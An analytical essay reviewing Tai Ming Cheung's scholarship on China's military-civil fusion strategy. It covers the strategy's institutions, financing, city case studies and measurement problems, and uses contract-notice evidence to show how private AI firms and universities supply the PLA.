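# Tai Ming Cheung on China's military-civil fusion strategy

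## Where military-civil fusion came from and who runs it

Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), or fusion for short, is Xi Jinping's strategy for joining China's civilian and defence economies into one system that serves both. It covers laboratories, arms factories, capital markets, transport and telecommunications. Xi made it a national priority in 2015, three years after he became leader. But Chinese leaders had been trying to bring the two economies closer since the early 1980s, under other names and with other aims.

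Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at UC San Diego and director of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, has studied those attempts for decades, after years in Asia as a journalist and risk consultant. His book *Fortifying China* (2009) covers the reform of the defence economy from the 1950s to the late 2000s, and *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) covers technology and security policy under Xi. *China's Efforts in Civil-Military Integration* (Cheung and Hagt, 2020) gives a detailed account of fusion itself, a subject on which Eric Hagt had written his doctorate. The US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School funded their research, which is worth bearing in mind when reading their advice to Washington.

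Cheung describes fusion as part of what he calls a techno-security state. In *Inside China's Techno-Security State*, Cheung (2022) defines this as a regime that puts innovation and security first because its leaders feel threatened and domestic groups press for security. He identifies five lines of effort in China: internal security, innovation, military strengthening, fusion, and protecting the economy against foreign shocks. The concept also applies to other countries. In *Back to the Future*, Cheung (2025) estimates that all the organisations serving national security, directly or indirectly, cost 5–6 per cent of GDP in China and 6–7 per cent in the United States. China's particular difficulty is a long-standing division between its civilian and defence economies.

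### The divided economy and the ladder of integration

The founders of the People's Republic created that division on purpose. According to Cheung and Hagt, they did so because they wanted tight secrecy around weapons work and, from the 1950s to the 1970s, put the arms industry ahead of civilian growth. Scarcity also contributed. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes a poor, war-damaged country that could afford only a few large projects and spent the money on nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. From 1962 a special Party commission oversaw these projects. Even then, separation was not the whole policy. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the roots of fusion to directives that Mao Zedong issued in 1956 on passing civilian technology to the military.

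The division between civilian and military industry in China outlasted the conditions that produced it. American contractors often do both kinds of work inside one company, while China's arms makers are state-owned groups with their own rules and habits. Every leader since Mao has had trouble connecting them to the rest of the economy.

Cheung and Hagt rank the possible relations between the two economies on a scale. Each step up promises more efficiency and more innovation.

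Complete separation is the lowest level and roughly describes China in the 1960s and 1970s. During those decades the government placed arms plants and institutes in western provinces such as Sichuan and Guizhou for strategic reasons, and local economies often still lag behind them in skill or output.

Conversion (*junzhuanmin*) came next and dominated from 1978 to the late 1990s, when defence budgets had fallen and factories with idle capacity turned to simple consumer goods. This kept the arms industry alive but did little to integrate it with civilian industry, since defence plants were competing with civilian firms rather than working with them.

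Spin-off and spin-on spread after the defence industry reforms of the late 1990s. In spin-off, a technology conceived for the armed forces is put to commercial use. The government promotes this by turning defence research institutes into businesses that can sell on the market. In spin-on, the armed forces adapt something from the commercial sector, often an off-the-shelf product. Neither requires the defence and commercial sectors to work together much.

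Dual-use programmes (*junmin liangyong*) aim for both civilian and military results from the start. The 863 Program, a state research scheme from the late 1980s, was an early example, and the industrial plan Made in China 2025 is a later one. Cooperation within these programmes can be close, but it seldom extends beyond the chosen technologies.

Civilian participation (*mincanjun*) means that firms outside the state-owned defence conglomerates work on defence projects, as when technology companies in Shenzhen supply the military with components. Most such firms remain third- and fourth-tier suppliers, several steps below the main contractor.

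Full fusion is the highest level, a single industrial base that can produce for the armed forces or the civilian market as the country needs. China has no example of it, and Cheung and Hagt consider it a long-term aspiration.

The scale is more useful for classifying activities than for dating periods, because several steps coexist. Beijing alone has conversion, spin-off, spin-on and civilian participation. The higher steps are politically harder because they involve more ministries, military departments and state firms, each with interests to defend, so much of the history of fusion concerns who has authority over whom.

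### From Deng to Xi

Deng Xiaoping wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy. In 1982 he announced a "sixteen-character" policy on combining military and commercial development, and he moved large parts of the defence industry to civilian production. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao gradually lowered barriers by letting civilian firms compete for military orders and defence firms raise money on the capital markets. Jiang's government had a new reason to care about military technology after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. It responded with a weapons programme known as 995, which the top leadership oversaw directly.

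Hu, in power from 2002 to 2012, tried to go further. His officials wrote a large body of rules, the most comprehensive being a 2010 blueprint known as Document 37, and began to think in terms of "fusing" the two economies rather than "combining" them. They also widened the aim beyond technology to capital, skilled people, facilities and information. The effort stalled, which Cheung and Hagt blame on poor coordination among the top decision-making bodies, inadequate rules for transferring technology between civilian and military owners, weak protection of intellectual property, and the lack of common technical standards.

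They write in one place that Hu's backing should have been enough to set fusion going, but in another that the leadership was not engaged enough. Both can be true if fusion depended on the rank of the officials running it. Until 2015, mid-level civilian and military officials ran it as an industrial policy for one sector, and nobody at that level could settle a dispute between a ministry and the army.

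Xi, too, had no plan for fusion when he came to power in November 2012. The Party congress that month repeated familiar language. A year later, a Party meeting on economic reform promised "mechanisms for unified leadership" and invited strong private firms into military research and production, but the early drafts of Xi's national innovation strategy left fusion out. In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, Cheung thinks Xi learned the value of fusion while in office. Xi was working on military modernisation, national security and technology at the same time, and came to see fusion as the link between them. He had also decided security mattered at least as much as growth, which gave him a reason to pursue fusion differently from his predecessors.

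Xi declared fusion a national priority in March 2015. In March 2016 the Politburo, the Party's central leadership body, approved fusion as a national strategy, along with a document on developing the economy and national defence together. The Party set up the Fusion Commission in January 2017. In March 2018 the leadership approved a "Military-Civil Fusion Development Strategy Outline", which it has never published, although the government was promoting the policy in public at the time.

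### The Fusion Commission

Military-civil fusion has to join the work of two bodies of equal rank. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the civilian economy, and the Central Military Commission commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Neither can give the other orders. Cheung and Hagt found similar problems of authority lower down. The civilian agency that regulates the defence conglomerates has less political status than they do. The military bureau in charge of fusion has little expertise and must rely on the equipment and science departments for it. Officials in the field had long complained that no organisation stood above both the civilian and military systems. Only the Party does, so the new commission had to be a Party body.

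Xi chairs the commission. According to the membership list that Cheung and Hagt compiled for 2017–18, his deputies were the premier, Li Keqiang, and two other members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. One of them, Han Zheng, also ran the commission's office, a job that would normally go to someone more junior. The two dozen or so members also included the ministers of education, science, industry, finance and transport, the heads of economic planning and internet control, and five senior officers. An official of the planning ministry said that the officers' seats gave the military a part in managing the national economy, a role that tradition and the constitution had denied it.

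Cheung and Hagt take the commission's rank as a sign that it makes real decisions. They also cite the four meetings it held and the more than a dozen plans, rules and opinions it produced in its first years. This is good evidence that the commission had authority, but weaker evidence that its work had an effect. They criticize the commission for having no counterparts at lower levels, which left local governments facing conglomerates far above them in rank. But *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, reports that every province set up a fusion commission after 2017.

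The Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, under the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang. In his late 2025 report, Cheung writes that the new commission handles mainly civilian science of strategic value, the Fusion Commission handles dual-use matters, and a group under the Central Military Commission, named after the 995 programme, handles defence science.

### Censorship and national strategic integration

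For several years the government advertised fusion by issuing policy documents, hosting trade fairs and encouraging open research on the subject. The publicity also gave foreign governments a name for something they feared. Cheung writes in *National Strategic Integration* (2023) that the authorities censored the term in 2019 as foreign criticism mounted. The term last appeared in the annual government work report that year. Listed companies followed by obscuring the name of a state investment fund for dual-use technology, according to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024). The Party's charter, however, still listed fusion among the Party's strategies after its revision in 2022.

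Another phrase took over, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which Cheung shortens to national strategic integration. He describes it as an attempt to pool the strategic resources of civil and military, central and provincial, and state and private bodies. Xi used the phrase at a meeting of the Fusion Commission in 2017 and again at that year's Party congress, but few people took it up at first. Cheung counted its appearances in four state news outlets and on the defence ministry's website. He found fewer than 20 a year on average from 2017 to 2021, a modest rise in 2022, and 127 between January and September 2023.

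The jump followed a speech that Xi gave to military delegates at the national parliament in March 2023. Cheung draws six priorities from it:

- joint work by civilian and military researchers on strategic projects, with self-reliance in advanced technology as the goal;
- faster progress in emerging technologies, AI among them;
- a defence industry whose supply chains can withstand shocks;
- larger strategic reserves and more strategic infrastructure;
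- economic planning that takes more account of defence;
- support for the PLA's goals for 2027, its centenary, and for its longer-term aim of becoming a world-class force.

National strategic integration seems to be a wider policy named after the goal of military-civil fusion. Cheung calls it the "successor" to fusion and describes fusion as "shelved", but both words are too strong. Kania (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described the integrated system as the objective of fusion from the start, and Cheung and Hagt had written much the same in 2020. A diagram in Cheung's 2023 brief lists the fusion strategy among the components of national strategic integration, and he cites a PLA scholar who puts the Fusion Commission in charge of designing the new system.

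When Cheung wrote that brief, officials had published no major document on national strategic integration. He considered whether the idea had gained little traction or the authorities did not want foreigners to notice it, and judged that the evidence heavily favoured the second explanation.

The history of fusion supports him, because it shows that the Chinese state has hidden an active programme before. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* documents several cases of work that continued after the label was dropped. Guangdong province's plan for 2021–25 barely mentions fusion in its main text, but an appendix lists a forthcoming plan for its "deep development", which never appeared in public. A marine laboratory in Qingdao, run jointly with the PLA Navy's submarine academy, removed fusion from its name but kept fitting underwater gliders with sensors for hunting submarines.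 Shandong's fusion office was still operating in 2025.

The timing fits the secrecy thesis less well. The government was still promoting fusion loudly in 2017 and 2018, so fear of foreign attention can hardly explain why the new phrase was so rare in those years. It was probably rare because it was still only the stated aim of fusion and not yet a separate policy. The later count also fits the thesis poorly, since a government trying to bury an idea would not let its own outlets print the phrase 127 times in nine months. Any plans behind the slogan, however, were not public.

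The programme may be secretive and still have gained little traction. A surviving office proves that a programme exists, but not that ministries and firms have changed how they work. Cheung has become more cautious on this point. In October 2023 he thought the leadership and management system for national strategic integration was largely in place. By May 2025, in *Back to the Future*, he was calling the approach a "black box" and "still in its infancy".

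In that brief, Cheung also argues that China has been militarising since the early 2020s, meaning that it has been preparing its whole economy for armed conflict, and that national strategic integration appears to be the main guide to the process. He cites Xi's call in May 2023 for "extreme thinking", which Chinese analysts connect with preparation for war, and the appointment to the Politburo in 2022 of four officials with close ties to the defence industry. These are signs of a general turn towards security, but the link to integration rests on Xi's list of priorities and Cheung's reading of it, because Xi never explained publicly what he meant by extreme thinking.

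The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, offers firmer evidence of traction. The outline that Beijing issued in March 2026 does not mention fusion directly. (Small Wars Journal reports that the previous plan still used the term, while the article in The Diplomat reports that it had already been dropped.) But the contents list of an English translation, *15th Five Year Plan 2026-2030*, includes a chapter on consolidating and enhancing "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities". The heading in the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, uses the same term that Cheung abbreviates.

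In 2023 Cheung told outsiders to expect few if any official documents on national strategic integration. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document, has a chapter on it. That is more openness than he foresaw, and it is evidence against the idea that the concept never caught on. The chapter's placement also suggests continuity with fusion. The 13th plan, issued in 2016 when the government still publicized fusion, covered the policy in a subsection of its part on military affairs, and the new chapter is in the corresponding part of the 15th.

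## How fusion works in practice and how far it has got

Cheung and Hagt study fusion as an innovation system, meaning everything that affects whether new technology appears and spreads. They sort its parts into seven factors: catalysts (Xi's backing and foreign threats), inputs (such as money), institutions (rules and habits), organisations, networks, local context, and outputs. They consider Xi's backing indispensable and expect fusion to founder if his successor cares less about it. Their figures cover 2015–2018, when the strategy was new.

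### Money

Between 2009 and 2018 the defence conglomerates doubled their assets, from about RMB 2 trillion to more than RMB 4 trillion. They could not have paid for this out of profits, which averaged RMB 68 billion a year towards the end of the period. That was a return on assets of 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent at Boeing. State spending on procurement was larger, at RMB 262 billion in 2018, but it was growing at about half the pace of 2008–2014. Cheung and Hagt conclude that the government turned to investors, through the stock market and state investment funds.

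Chinese writers call the stock-market route "asset securitisation" and use the term loosely. Typically a conglomerate lists a subsidiary in Shanghai or Shenzhen and sells shares or bonds in it. It can also bundle assets that are hard to sell and offer financial institutions a claim on them. More than a hundred listed defence companies raised an estimated US$63 billion between 2010 and 2016. On average, a conglomerate had put 33 per cent of its assets on the market, a share known as its securitisation rate. Weighted by value, the average was 40 per cent, because the three largest conglomerates had the highest rates. Chinese analysts took 70–80 per cent, the rate they attributed to American defence firms, as the standard to reach. Three conglomerates set targets of 45, 70 and 80 per cent for 2020, but had reached 25, 47 and 35 per cent respectively when Cheung and Hagt wrote.

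A 2015 reform encouraged private investors to take stakes in state firms, partly to raise money and partly so that market pressure would improve the way managers ran them. But the state held on average 51 per cent of the core listed companies and kept complete control of the parent groups. Outside shareholders supplied capital but got little power over who ran a company or which suppliers it used.

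Government guidance funds were meant to help young firms that ordinary venture capital neglected. A ministry or local government puts in seed money, private investors join it in subsidiary funds, and these buy stakes in companies. By late 2018 there were more than 2,000 guidance funds, with a combined target of RMB 12.3 trillion (US$1.89 trillion), but they had raised only about RMB 3.7 trillion. By one Chinese estimate, as much as 57 per cent of this money had not yet been invested. That would leave about RMB 1.6 trillion invested, an eighth of the target.

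Only part of this concerned defence. Funds named for fusion accounted for about RMB 260 billion, and local governments had set up most of them. For the wider group of dual-use funds, Cheung and Hagt give RMB 3.5 trillion in their text and RMB 1.2 trillion in an appendix, although the appendix's subtotals add up to nearly RMB 1.5 trillion. According to a note, the appendix figure covers only funds that are easy to identify as dual-use, while the figure in the text comes from a presentation that Cheung gave to a US defence official in 2018. Neither figure measures spending on weapons, because outsiders do not know how much money from most of the funds reaches defence work.

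Officials ran many of the guidance funds. In late 2016 government departments directly appointed up to 52 per cent of the management teams. These managers were under pressure to preserve state assets, so they preferred established companies, some of them state-owned, to start-ups. The funds also had a stated goal of modernising state firms, including the defence conglomerates. Local governments wanted the money spent locally even where they had few projects worth backing. Private investors had reason to hesitate too, because it was hard to get their money out. Chinese data show only 57 exits, such as flotations and mergers, from guidance-fund projects between 2008 and 2017.

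Money meant to open the monopolies strengthened them instead, because the conglomerates could expand without giving up control or sharing their contracts. Cheung and Hagt say only that the financial markets "may be helping" to consolidate the monopolies. Their caution is justified, because the conglomerates were gaining influence before the new money arrived. They count one defence-industry figure on the Party's Central Committee in 2002, eight in 2012 and eighteen in 2017, including alternates. The markets clearly worked as a source of funds, though. In *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, Cheung (2023) told a US congressional commission that they had given defence and dual-use research a significant boost.

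### Access and authority

A private firm with capital still has to find out what the PLA wants to buy. In 2015 the PLA opened a procurement website, which by early 2018 had more than 16,000 registered entities and had carried over 4,500 notices. It also published some 3,000 defence patents that the authorities declassified in 2017. Registration shows interest, but Cheung and Hagt give no figure for the contracts that followed. They cite an analysis by Meia Nouwens and Helena Legarda, who found that the patents were released slowly, covered a narrow range of technologies and came mostly from state-owned firms.

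The government had designated 32 "demonstration bases" for fusion in 22 provinces and cities by mid-2018. The theory is that defence and commercial firms learn from each other when they are neighbours. Results were uneven, and two experiments in Beijing, the Blue Whale project and the Sijiqing park, never got started.

Cheung and Hagt are more hopeful about go-between organisations, whose retired officers and former defence engineers explain military purchasing to commercial firms. An alliance in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, had over 600 members. In Shenzhen the Huachuang centre, which describes itself as non-governmental, did work that officials normally keep for themselves, and the local defence office was wary of it. The centre was new for the Chinese system, but in its first two years it recommended just over ten private firms for the procurement network.

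None of these channels gave anyone the power to make a conglomerate share its work. The regulator, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, ranks as a vice-ministry, while most of the conglomerates rank as ministries. Several conglomerate leaders sat on the Central Committee, but the regulator's head did not. The regulator's main leverage was a fund for modernising defence plants, which Cheung and Hagt put at RMB 100 billion over ten years. People they interviewed in Beijing said the regulator would have had little influence without this money.

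The PLA, fusion's strongest advocate, had almost no presence in local government. Its provincial commands had once handled mobilisation and some local procurement, and might have brought officers and city planners together, but the military reforms of 2015 cut back those duties. The officers who remained at the local level mostly checked quality in factories. Cities therefore drew up their industrial plans without a military official to tell them what the armed forces would need.

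### Mianyang, Shenzhen and Beijing

Cities do much of the practical work of fusion. Cheung and Hagt compare them on whether the local economy and the defence industry based there have anything to offer each other, on the city's relations with the central government and its firms, and on how well the city governs itself.

Mianyang, in Sichuan, is typical of the interior cities where Mao's government placed arms plants. It is home to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. The government chose Mianyang for its first fusion park and set up an 18-member group under a vice-premier to support it. These steps achieved little. Local firms lack the skills the academy needs, the academy far outranks the city government, and businesses complain of a slow bureaucracy. Most fusion there is still conversion, the use of defense technology and factories to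 make civilian products.

Shenzhen is home to Huawei, ZTE, Tencent and thousands of smaller manufacturers, but it has no major conglomerate and few state laboratories. The city takes pride in a small government that leaves business alone. This has helped its commercial growth, but private firms need strong official support to enter the defence system. Shenzhen's firms sell components to the military, but they had no part in China's airborne early-warning aircraft, even though several had worked on similar technology for "smart city" systems.

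In Beijing, state laboratories and leading universities cooperate with the defence industry on selected projects, but technology spread between the defence and civilian economies only slightly better than it had a decade earlier. The city has the conglomerates, the best universities, a large private technology sector and the ministries, so a shortage of suitable partners cannot explain this. Cheung and Hagt put much of the blame on fragmented government. Districts compete with one another, several layers of administration run their own fusion offices, and the central authorities have been moving manufacturing out of the city, which might want to keep it.

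The comparison draws mainly on Hagt's doctoral interviews and uses one city for each type, so it illustrates an explanation more than it tests one. Beijing is still the most informative case, because fusion should have gone furthest there if it depended mostly on bringing capable firms and laboratories together.

### Measuring fusion

Local governments have a motive to report success, and no agreed yardstick restrains them. In 2015 Mianyang's Party secretary announced fusion output of RMB 150 billion and a "degree of fusion" of 70 per cent. According to Cheung and Hagt, the city got this figure by dividing the output of its science park by the output of Mianyang as a whole, which implies a total of about RMB 214 billion:

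150 ÷ 214 ≈ 0.70

This figure measures the park's share of the local economy, not whether civilian and defence firms work together. A new civilian factory in the park would raise it. Much of the output was ordinary civilian production by firms whose military ties were long past. The city's largest company, Changhong, is a former defence enterprise that now does very little defence work.

National figures are better, but easy to misread. Two military publications report that two-thirds of the enterprises approved for defence work are civilian and that a third of those are private. The private share of all approved enterprises is therefore:

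2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 22 per cent

The other civilian enterprises, 44 per cent of the total, are outside the defence industry but are not private. The figures also count enterprises regardless of what they sell, so a supplier of screws counts the same as a missile factory. The PLA's figure of almost 10,000 firms that had joined defence work by the end of 2017 has the same weakness, and was less than 0.1 per cent of all Chinese firms. Researchers have tried counting joint patents and scientific papers instead, but few of these concern defence specifically.

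Cheung and Hagt prefer to look at the position civilian firms occupy. Their first test is whether these firms have moved up from the third and fourth supplier tiers to the first and second, which very few had done.

The second test is whether any private firm acts as lead system integrator, the contractor that assembles components, subsystems and software into a finished weapon. Cheung and Hagt found none that did. This role would be hard to fake because a conglomerate would have to lose a major programme to an outsider, which could hardly happen without support from the top leadership.

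The integrator test is very demanding, and a country could get a good deal of military value from its private sector without passing it. Cheung and Hagt note that private companies were becoming seriously involved in newer fields such as robotics, drones and artificial intelligence, through joint research and licensing. It was unclear how large a part those companies played, and finding out would take detailed study of individual firms.

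### The verdict of 2022 and later evidence

Cheung's *Innovate to Dominate* repeats much of this diagnosis. Bitzinger's (2023) review, also titled *Innovate to Dominate*, reports that fusion still faced structural, normative, institutional and operational obstacles. Bitzinger mentions a 2015 speech, quoted by Cheung, in which Xi deplored the lack of policies, coordination and management for fusion. The speech predates the Fusion Commission, so it is better evidence of Xi's reasons for acting than of the state of fusion in 2022. The China Project's review, *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*, adds that most Chinese professionals spend their whole careers inside one bureaucratic system, and that the state had done little to train anyone to work across the divide.

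In *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance*, Cheung (2022) wrote that mixing between the civilian and military sectors had "yet to make a significant impact", but that the foundations were in place and the prospects were positive. China hoped to match the extent of American integration within about a decade. This optimism rests on Xi's personal leadership, but by 2022 Xi had been leading the effort for seven years and, by Cheung's account, the structural barriers were still high.

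Since then Chinese arms production has become formidable. In May 2025 Cheung saw growing evidence that much of the industry was working at a wartime tempo. He cites a US admiral's estimate that Chinese yards build six warships and two submarines a year, compared with 1.8 warships and 1.4 submarines in the United States. He also calculates that China has added about 35 nuclear warheads a year under Xi. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) lists electromagnetic catapults for aircraft carriers, new stealth fighters and hypersonic weapons among the products of the past decade.

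This is consistent with the verdict on fusion, since shipbuilding and missiles are the conglomerates' traditional business. Cheung and Hagt had expected that military modernisation might continue quickly without much commercial participation. The naval figures are also less dramatic than "wartime tempo" suggests. China's fleet of major warships and submarines grew from 131 to 211 between 2010 and 2020, also by eight a year, although the newer ships are larger and more advanced.

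In his 2023 testimony, Cheung described reforms to open the defence industry to competition and tackle monopolies and corruption, so the conglomerates evidently still held monopolies. Two years later, he counted six Party secretaries and one governor with defence-industry backgrounds across China's 34 provincial-level administrations. These officials might use their contacts to bring the civilian and defence economies together or to protect their former employers, but their rise gives no sign that the industry has lost political influence.

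Change is most likely in fields where the conglomerates do not have a long lead. Cheung writes that since the early 2020s, Chinese policymakers have distinguished the traditional arms industry from a new one for space, cyber operations, artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. The shipbuilding and missile groups can cover the sea and space, but he thinks cyber and AI will require "truly new industrial capabilities". His brief describes Xi's priorities for these fields but does not break down suppliers by tier or name a private lead integrator, so the 2022 finding still holds. Cheung describes national strategic integration as still in its infancy, which implies that the optimistic forecast is unproven.

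### What the two countries spend

One purpose of fusion is to make weapons cheaper. Cheung and Hagt judged that the Chinese system had become better and faster, "but not necessarily cheaper". China's official defence budget, which The Star puts at about US$277 billion for 2026, is far below American spending of roughly US$997 billion in 2024, but it leaves a lot out. According to Cheung, Western estimates of Chinese defence spending are 25–40 per cent higher, which would bring it to around 2 per cent of GDP, compared with 3.4 per cent in the United States. Most military research is funded from other parts of the state budget. From a study of central government accounts for 2011, Cheung estimates that undisclosed science spending, mostly by the PLA and the defence-industry regulator, came to about RMB 110 billion, equal to 18 per cent of that year's defence budget. The defence budget also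 excludes capital that the conglomerates raise from investors.

Cheung's estimates of 5–6 per cent of GDP for China and 6–7 per cent for the United States use a broader measure, which he calls the "techno-security burden". The China Project's review of *Innovate to Dominate* gives 3.5 per cent for China and about 6 per cent for the United States, but Cheung cites the same book for his 5–6 per cent. The reviewer may have used a figure covering only organisations devoted mainly to national security, so Cheung's own restatement is safer to use. On the review's figures, China's burden is little more than half the American one as a share of GDP, while on Cheung's the two are close.

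## What fusion means for Chinese AI firms and universities

Artificial intelligence should be one of the easier fields for private firms to enter, because much of the expertise is in commercial companies and universities. Cheung writes mainly about the government's plans for military AI, and most of the evidence on who supplies it comes from other researchers.

### AI in the plans

In 2017 the military's science and technology commission and the civilian science ministry issued a five-year plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology. According to Cheung and Hagt, it called for an integrated system of advanced research in eight areas, including AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. They write that Chinese leaders believe a technological revolution is under way in information and autonomous systems. Such revolutions are rare, so the leaders want civilian and military researchers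 to work together while China has a chance to become a technological leader.

The Five-Year Plan for 2021–25 promised national laboratories in six areas, including AI. Cheung discusses the laboratories under joint work on strategic projects, the first of Xi's 2023 priorities for national strategic integration. Because the laboratories are state institutions, they can expand military AI research without giving private firms a larger part in it.

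In his 2025 brief, Cheung traces the distinction between a traditional and a new arms industry to Xi's speech at the Party congress of October 2022. Xi wanted the traditional industry to provide a stronger strategic deterrent and develop major weapons faster. He wanted the new one to support larger space, cyber and information forces and make quicker progress on unmanned and AI-enabled weapons. In March 2024 he told military delegates that "a rare opportunity" had opened in emerging fields.

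Cheung argues that these weapons require "truly new industrial capabilities." The conglomerates developed by designing and producing conventional and strategic weapons, but the new systems depend on gathering and processing battlefield information quickly, and on AI that can steer unmanned vehicles or help commanders make decisions. Experience building hulls or rocket motors is of little use for that. Cheung does not say whether the conglomerates should develop the missing skills themselves or buy them from private firms. Only buying them would do much to advance fusion.

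### How an AI firm enters defence work

A private firm needs official approval before it can bid for many defence projects. About 1,000 private firms held the certificate for weapons research and production in 2016, and about 2,300 held a similar permit for equipment manufacturers in 2018 (Kania 2023, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*). Getting certified was slow and expensive, and the government later cut the number of certificates from four to three.

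Ownership can be a harder obstacle. Kania and Lorand Laskai's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that firms with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the necessary licences. Officials might make exceptions for especially valuable companies, but the rule would shut out many of China's leading technology firms. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

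An approved firm can register on the PLA's procurement website and start bidding. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that even small contracts are worth having, because a firm that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for work the PLA doesn't advertise. Margins can also be higher than in the civilian market, and registered suppliers are eligible for subsidies. Kania describes two less formal routes into military work: a PLA Rocket Force competition in AI image recognition, and a military unit, first set up in Shenzhen, that looks for commercial technology it can adapt quickly.

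The firm may then supply a component for someone else's system or a standalone product, such as a robot, a drone or navigation software. Some companies also do joint research. Cheung and Hagt give the example of Baidu, the search and AI company, but they cite a 2017 newspaper report about Baidu setting up a national laboratory for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The report is evidence that Baidu cooperated with the state, but not necessarily with the armed forces.

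CNAS has more direct evidence. Baidu and the military electronics conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) had a joint laboratory that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek also helped the PLA's equipment department run a contest in machine reading for military intelligence.

Cheung and Hagt could not tell how deeply such firms were involved, partly because, as their interviews suggested, private companies play down defence work to avoid attention. Companies with foreign customers have even more reason to play it down. The lack of a known military contract is therefore poor evidence that a company has none.

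### Evidence from contract notices

The 2025 study by McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cites Cheung and draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a wide range of technology as AI-related, including language models, autonomous vehicles, simulators and logistics systems. CSET had also used contract records in 2021, when it judged that the PLA was investing about as much in AI as the US military.

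1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more and sorted them into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Number | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
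| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

(The two counts for state-owned firms follow from the study's other figures.) The nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but much less of the money:

100.8 ÷ (242.9 + 100.8 + 43.4) ≈ 0.26

Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned firm. This complicates Cheung's contrast between old and new industries, since at least one conglomerate already makes command systems and software for drone swarms.

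The sample has serious gaps because it leaves out classified contracts and about a quarter of the notices give no price. The contracts with prices total $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The label "nontraditional" also depends on what companies disclose. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of these vendors with 20 contracts, was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when a group that included iFlytek executives took it over. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body.

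Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned firms. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the view that state firms face little competition. The evidence is weak because the notices name only the three best bids and the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice. The two groups may also have bid for different kinds of work.

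The PLA published 1,039 AI notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (the study reports 16 per cent). Their value rose by 12.5 per cent.

These counts cannot refute Cheung and Hagt's finding that few private firms rise above the lower supplier tiers. A firm's tier is its place in the supply chain for a particular weapon, whereas an award notice records a direct sale to the PLA. A company that sells the PLA a $170,000 simulator is the main contractor for the simulator, but it may have no part in building a fighter. If a conglomerate buys a component from a private firm, the purchase would not normally appear in the PLA's notices. Cheung and Hagt knew that private firms sold stand-alone technologies to the military, and the study shows that hundreds of firms now do so in AI alone.

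The contents of individual contracts are more useful for judging a firm's position. iFlytek Digital's contracts included a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system. PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed in Shanghai, won $572,622 for a data-analysis and AI system and $222,111 for a drone training simulator. JOUAV, a drone maker in Sichuan, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. The study draws on notices, company websites and business records, but includes no comment from the companies.

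Sichuan Tengden, the case most relevant to the tiers, sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying a complete military system. Tengden comes close to being the private lead system integrator that Cheung and Hagt could not find.

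Tengden is a qualified exception, though. Its founder had been a deputy director at an aircraft design institute belonging to one of the conglomerates, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. A medium-sized drone is also a much smaller project than a warship or fighter, and McFaul and colleagues accept that the conglomerates are still shielded from competition for major weapons. Still, Tengden shows that a newcomer can sell a finished weapon in a field where the conglomerates are less dominant.

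### Universities

Cheung and Hagt credit universities more than private firms for China's military progress. They say the state academies, national laboratories and defence universities helped to transform weapons research, as did civilian universities "to a lesser extent". The PLA also made direct agreements with research universities through its Strategic Support Force, which at the time handled space, cyber and electronic warfare.

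The defence universities include the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which come under the industry ministry and work closely with the arms industry. CNAS found that several hundred universities took military money, taught military students, did defence research or had set up special laboratories for it. These activities differ greatly, so the total is a poor guide to how much any one university contributes.

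The contract notices largely support Cheung and Hagt's ranking. The Seven Sons won 114 AI contracts, an average of about 16 each, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with its many institutes, won 92. Other institutions, most of them civilian universities, won slightly more than those two groups combined but averaged fewer than five each.

The civilian universities' work went beyond basic science. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, including research on controlling the decision-making part of a neural network. East China Normal University won five, one of them for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

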